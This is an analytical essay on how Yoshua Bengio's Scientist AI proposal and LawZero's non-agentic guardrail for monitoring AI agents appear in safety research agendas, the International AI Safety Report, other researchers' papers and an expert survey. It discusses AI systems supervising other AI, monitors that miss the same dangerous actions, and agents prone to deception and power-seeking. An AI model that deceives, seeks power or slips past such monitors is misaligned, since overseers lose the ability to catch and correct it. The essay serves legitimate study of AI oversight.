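Together, the changes suggest that researchers find Scientist AI more useful as an addition to agents than as a replacement for them. LawZero reached a similar view when it decided to start with the guardrail. The 2025 paper proposed a wider role, since two of its three uses for Scientist AI, faster science and research on safe superintelligence, don't involve monitoring an agent. Neither edition mentions Scientist AI in connection with those two uses.

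### The gap it might fill

Another priority in the same list describes the problem that LawZero is trying to solve. AI developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests, and the 2026 edition says that nobody has verified the supervisors' alignment. It calls for research on how to tell whether such a supervisor is trustworthy. LawZero's work would merit attention under this priority if its tests on small models showed that a Predictor was more honest than an ordinary model of the same size.

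They also warn that better oversight is not automatically good for safety, because developers could use it to build systems too capable for people to monitor reliably. They use the term "safetywashing" for research that is promoted as safety work but has no net safety benefit. Bengio's other critics have mostly not raised this warning, which comes shortly before the passage on Scientist AI and applies to every method in that section.

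This could happen with a guardrail. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it cut the risk of each action an agent takes by 90%, and companies then felt safe enough to let their agents take 20 times as many actions. The total risk would double. Wiblin suggests that banks and armed forces might buy an early Scientist AI. Those organisations now hold back from using agents, so a guardrail could lead them to use agents more. Bengio could answer that companies are deploying agents anyway, so a guardrail would mostly protect actions that would have happened without it. That is probably true of software companies but less clearly true of armies.

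The contributors also mark certain subjects as areas of mutual interest, where rivals lose little by sharing their research. Their examples include filters for dangerous training data, reporting of serious incidents, and hardware that can prove what a computer is running. They do not mark non-agentic guardrails this way, though they say they have not marked every case. Scientist AI is a less obvious candidate than a pure safety device would be, because Bengio expects it to also reason better than ordinary models, and a company or country that believed him might prefer to keep the method to itself.

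### Who wrote the passages

Bengio helped produce both editions, so the passages are not independent evidence of interest in his idea. In 2025 he and Tegmark sat on the eight-member committee that prepared the first draft. The committee sent the draft to all the participants and revised it over several rounds of comments. In 2026 both men were on a 14-member steering committee. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the February 2025 paper with Bengio, coordinated the writing of the first edition with four others and was one of three lead writers of the second. The contributors in 2026 also included Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president, and Jaan Tallinn, one of its first donors.

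Scientist AI's inclusion is unsurprising given who wrote the document. The changes are more informative, because Bengio had little reason to want his own proposal described more cautiously or the research direction closest to it removed. Probably either someone else asked for those changes or the writers thought the wider group would no longer accept the old wording. It is harder to interpret why guardrails were added to the summary for policymakers, since Bengio and Ramadori would both have welcomed that.

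Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed to both editions, and presumably none of them objected strongly enough to have the passage removed. This is very weak evidence of support, because a contributor can accept 50 words in a long agenda without expecting the idea to work, and one who specialises in, say, watermarking may not have read them closely. The committee drew the first edition partly from existing research agendas by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. A favourable passage in a new agenda from one of those organisations, written without Bengio, would be much stronger evidence.

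### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio has a larger role in the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. It summarises for governments what scientists know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and the methods for making it safe. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, in the UK, commissioned the series, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and together had full discretion over the content.

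The series can describe Scientist AI but not recommend it. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says on its web page *International AI safety report 2026* (first published in 2025 and since updated) that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. A government that cited the report as a reason to fund LawZero would be adding its own judgement.

The dates also limit what each edition could contain:

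- Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, published the first full edition in January 2025, a month before the paper that set out Scientist AI in full. Only the 2023 sketch and the mathematical work of 2024 were public.
- The first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in October and dealt with new capabilities and what they mean for risk. A proposed safety design was outside its main subject.
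- The second full edition came out in February 2026, a month before the training method and five months before the safety theorem.

The next full edition will be the first that can assess the version LawZero is now building, and by then there may also be experimental results to discuss.

Bengio's position as chair will make that discussion hard to interpret. He could use the report to promote his proposal, but he also has a strong reason to hold back, because governments would trust the report less if it seemed to favour his own project. The report might therefore include a paragraph on Scientist AI because of his influence or omit one because of his restraint, but an expert who had never discussed the matter with him could equally have made either choice.

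There is some evidence that the report does not simply repeat its chair's views or make the case for Scientist AI. Bengio founded LawZero because he takes the danger of losing control of AI very seriously. But the January 2025 edition, in a passage that the first Singapore Consensus quotes, states that expert opinion on the likelihood of this "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but worth attention because the harm would be so severe.

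The contributors and advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, also disagree with one another. Yejin Choi, who argued in Davos for an AI with human values instead of one without goals, co-wrote the January 2025 edition. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such warnings. With such a group, Bengio would find it difficult to include an enthusiastic account of his own design, though he could more easily include a neutral sentence about it.

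LawZero overlaps with the two organisations that shared the secretariat for the October 2025 update, Mila and the UK AI Security Institute, though their opinions overlap less. Mila is LawZero's operating partner, and Mila's head sits on LawZero's board. LawZero's website also lists the AI Security Institute's chief scientist as part of its team. These ties don't show that anyone influenced the text on LawZero's behalf, but a sceptical government would want to hear about Scientist AI from someone more independent of LawZero.

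When Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on AI incidents in the autumn of 2026, he was giving his own views. If he describes Scientist AI to a council or a parliament, that is evidence that he has access to governments, but only a resolution or report that takes up the idea would show that they agree with him.

### How other researchers cite the 2025 paper

Papers by researchers outside LawZero avoid most of these problems. Citation counts would be a poor measure of these researchers' opinions, since an objection counts the same as praise. Three papers from the first year after the proposal's publication show how differently authors use it.

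*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares AI safety methods to see whether they would fail for the same reasons. In the safety-by-design category, it considers only Scientist AI, which its authors call the "most holistic framework" they know. They describe the proposal as a bet on an architecture that directs growing ability into explaining and predicting the world rather than open-ended action. If the bet succeeds, they expect less deception and power-seeking.

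The paper's question about shared failures is also the right one to ask about the guardrail. If an existing monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and Scientist AI independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same ones, 10% still get through and the second monitor adds nothing. Choosing Scientist AI to represent a whole category recognises how fully Bengio's group worked out the plan, but does not imply that the two monitors would fail independently.

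*AI and World Models* (2026) uses Scientist AI as the starting point for a rival called Engineer AI, which would design a device or a program, discuss the requirements with the user, and produce a proof that the design is safe enough. Ordinary software would then check the proof. The advantage over Scientist AI is that nobody would have to trust a neural network's estimate of harm, because checking a symbolic proof is much easier than finding one and needs no AI.

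Engineer AI has a weakness, which the author acknowledges: any proof of safety depends on a model of the world. Even a flawless proof that a bridge will stand is worthless if the model has the wrong strength for the steel. Bengio's group faces the same difficulty when it assumes that the true explanation is among those the system considers. Engineer AI would probably work best where people already have good models, as in much of engineering, and would struggle with questions such as whether a message will harm its reader.

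*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) is the most critical of the three. It argues on theoretical grounds that a Scientist AI could not reliably filter out every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. Bengio's group requires the Scientist AI to be as capable as the agent, but this raises a different objection, that there is no clear reason to use an untrusted agent when a trustworthy system has similar abilities and costs about as much to run.

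One possible answer is that the agent has practical skills that a predictor lacks, such as navigating a web page. Another is that companies will run agents whatever anyone recommends, so the useful comparison is between an agent with a guardrail and one without. Bengio comes close to accepting the objection in his newer plan to build an agent from Scientist AI itself, which would remove the need for the untrusted system.

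### What an expert survey can measure

Surveys could show what researchers think of Scientist AI without relying on the few who write about it. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts from universities, industry and civil society to rate 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. The experts scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance, meaning how likely the research was to reduce harm from AI significantly, and on tractability, meaning whether US$10 million could produce significant progress. The researchers wanted to find where an extra dollar would reduce risk the most.

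Asking about importance and tractability separately suits the dispute over Scientist AI. Many critics accept that a working version would be valuable but doubt that anyone can build one in time, so they might rate it high on importance and low on tractability. A single question about whether the idea is promising would not show that difference.

The sum of US$10 million matters a great deal, though. It is less than 5% of what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero, and at most about 1% of the cost of a full-scale system, which Bengio estimates in the billions. It could pay for useful experiments on small models. An expert who counts good results from such experiments as significant progress might answer 4, while one who is thinking of a finished guardrail might answer 1, even if they agree about everything else.

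The small sample also limits how finely the results can be ranked. O'Brien and colleagues encouraged the experts to rate only the areas they knew well. If each expert had rated 20 areas, each area would have received about ten ratings on average. With a typical spread of one point between experts, an area's average score would be uncertain by about 0.7 points in either direction, so a 3.5 would be hard to distinguish from a 4. Asking specialists improves the quality of each answer but may raise the scores, because people tend to work on subjects they think are important.

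The survey came out in May 2025, three months after the main paper on Scientist AI and a month before LawZero existed. The experts could not have considered the training method, the safety theorem or the planned agent. Their score for a broad area such as monitoring agents would also be weak evidence of what they think of Bengio's particular approach.

A more useful survey would describe the current design and ask researchers to estimate separately how likely a Predictor is to match an ordinary model of the same size, how likely a guardrail based on it is to catch dangerous actions that existing monitors miss, and how likely LawZero is to have the guardrail ready within three years. Their answers would show which step they doubt, and repeating the survey after the first experiments would show whether the results had changed their minds.
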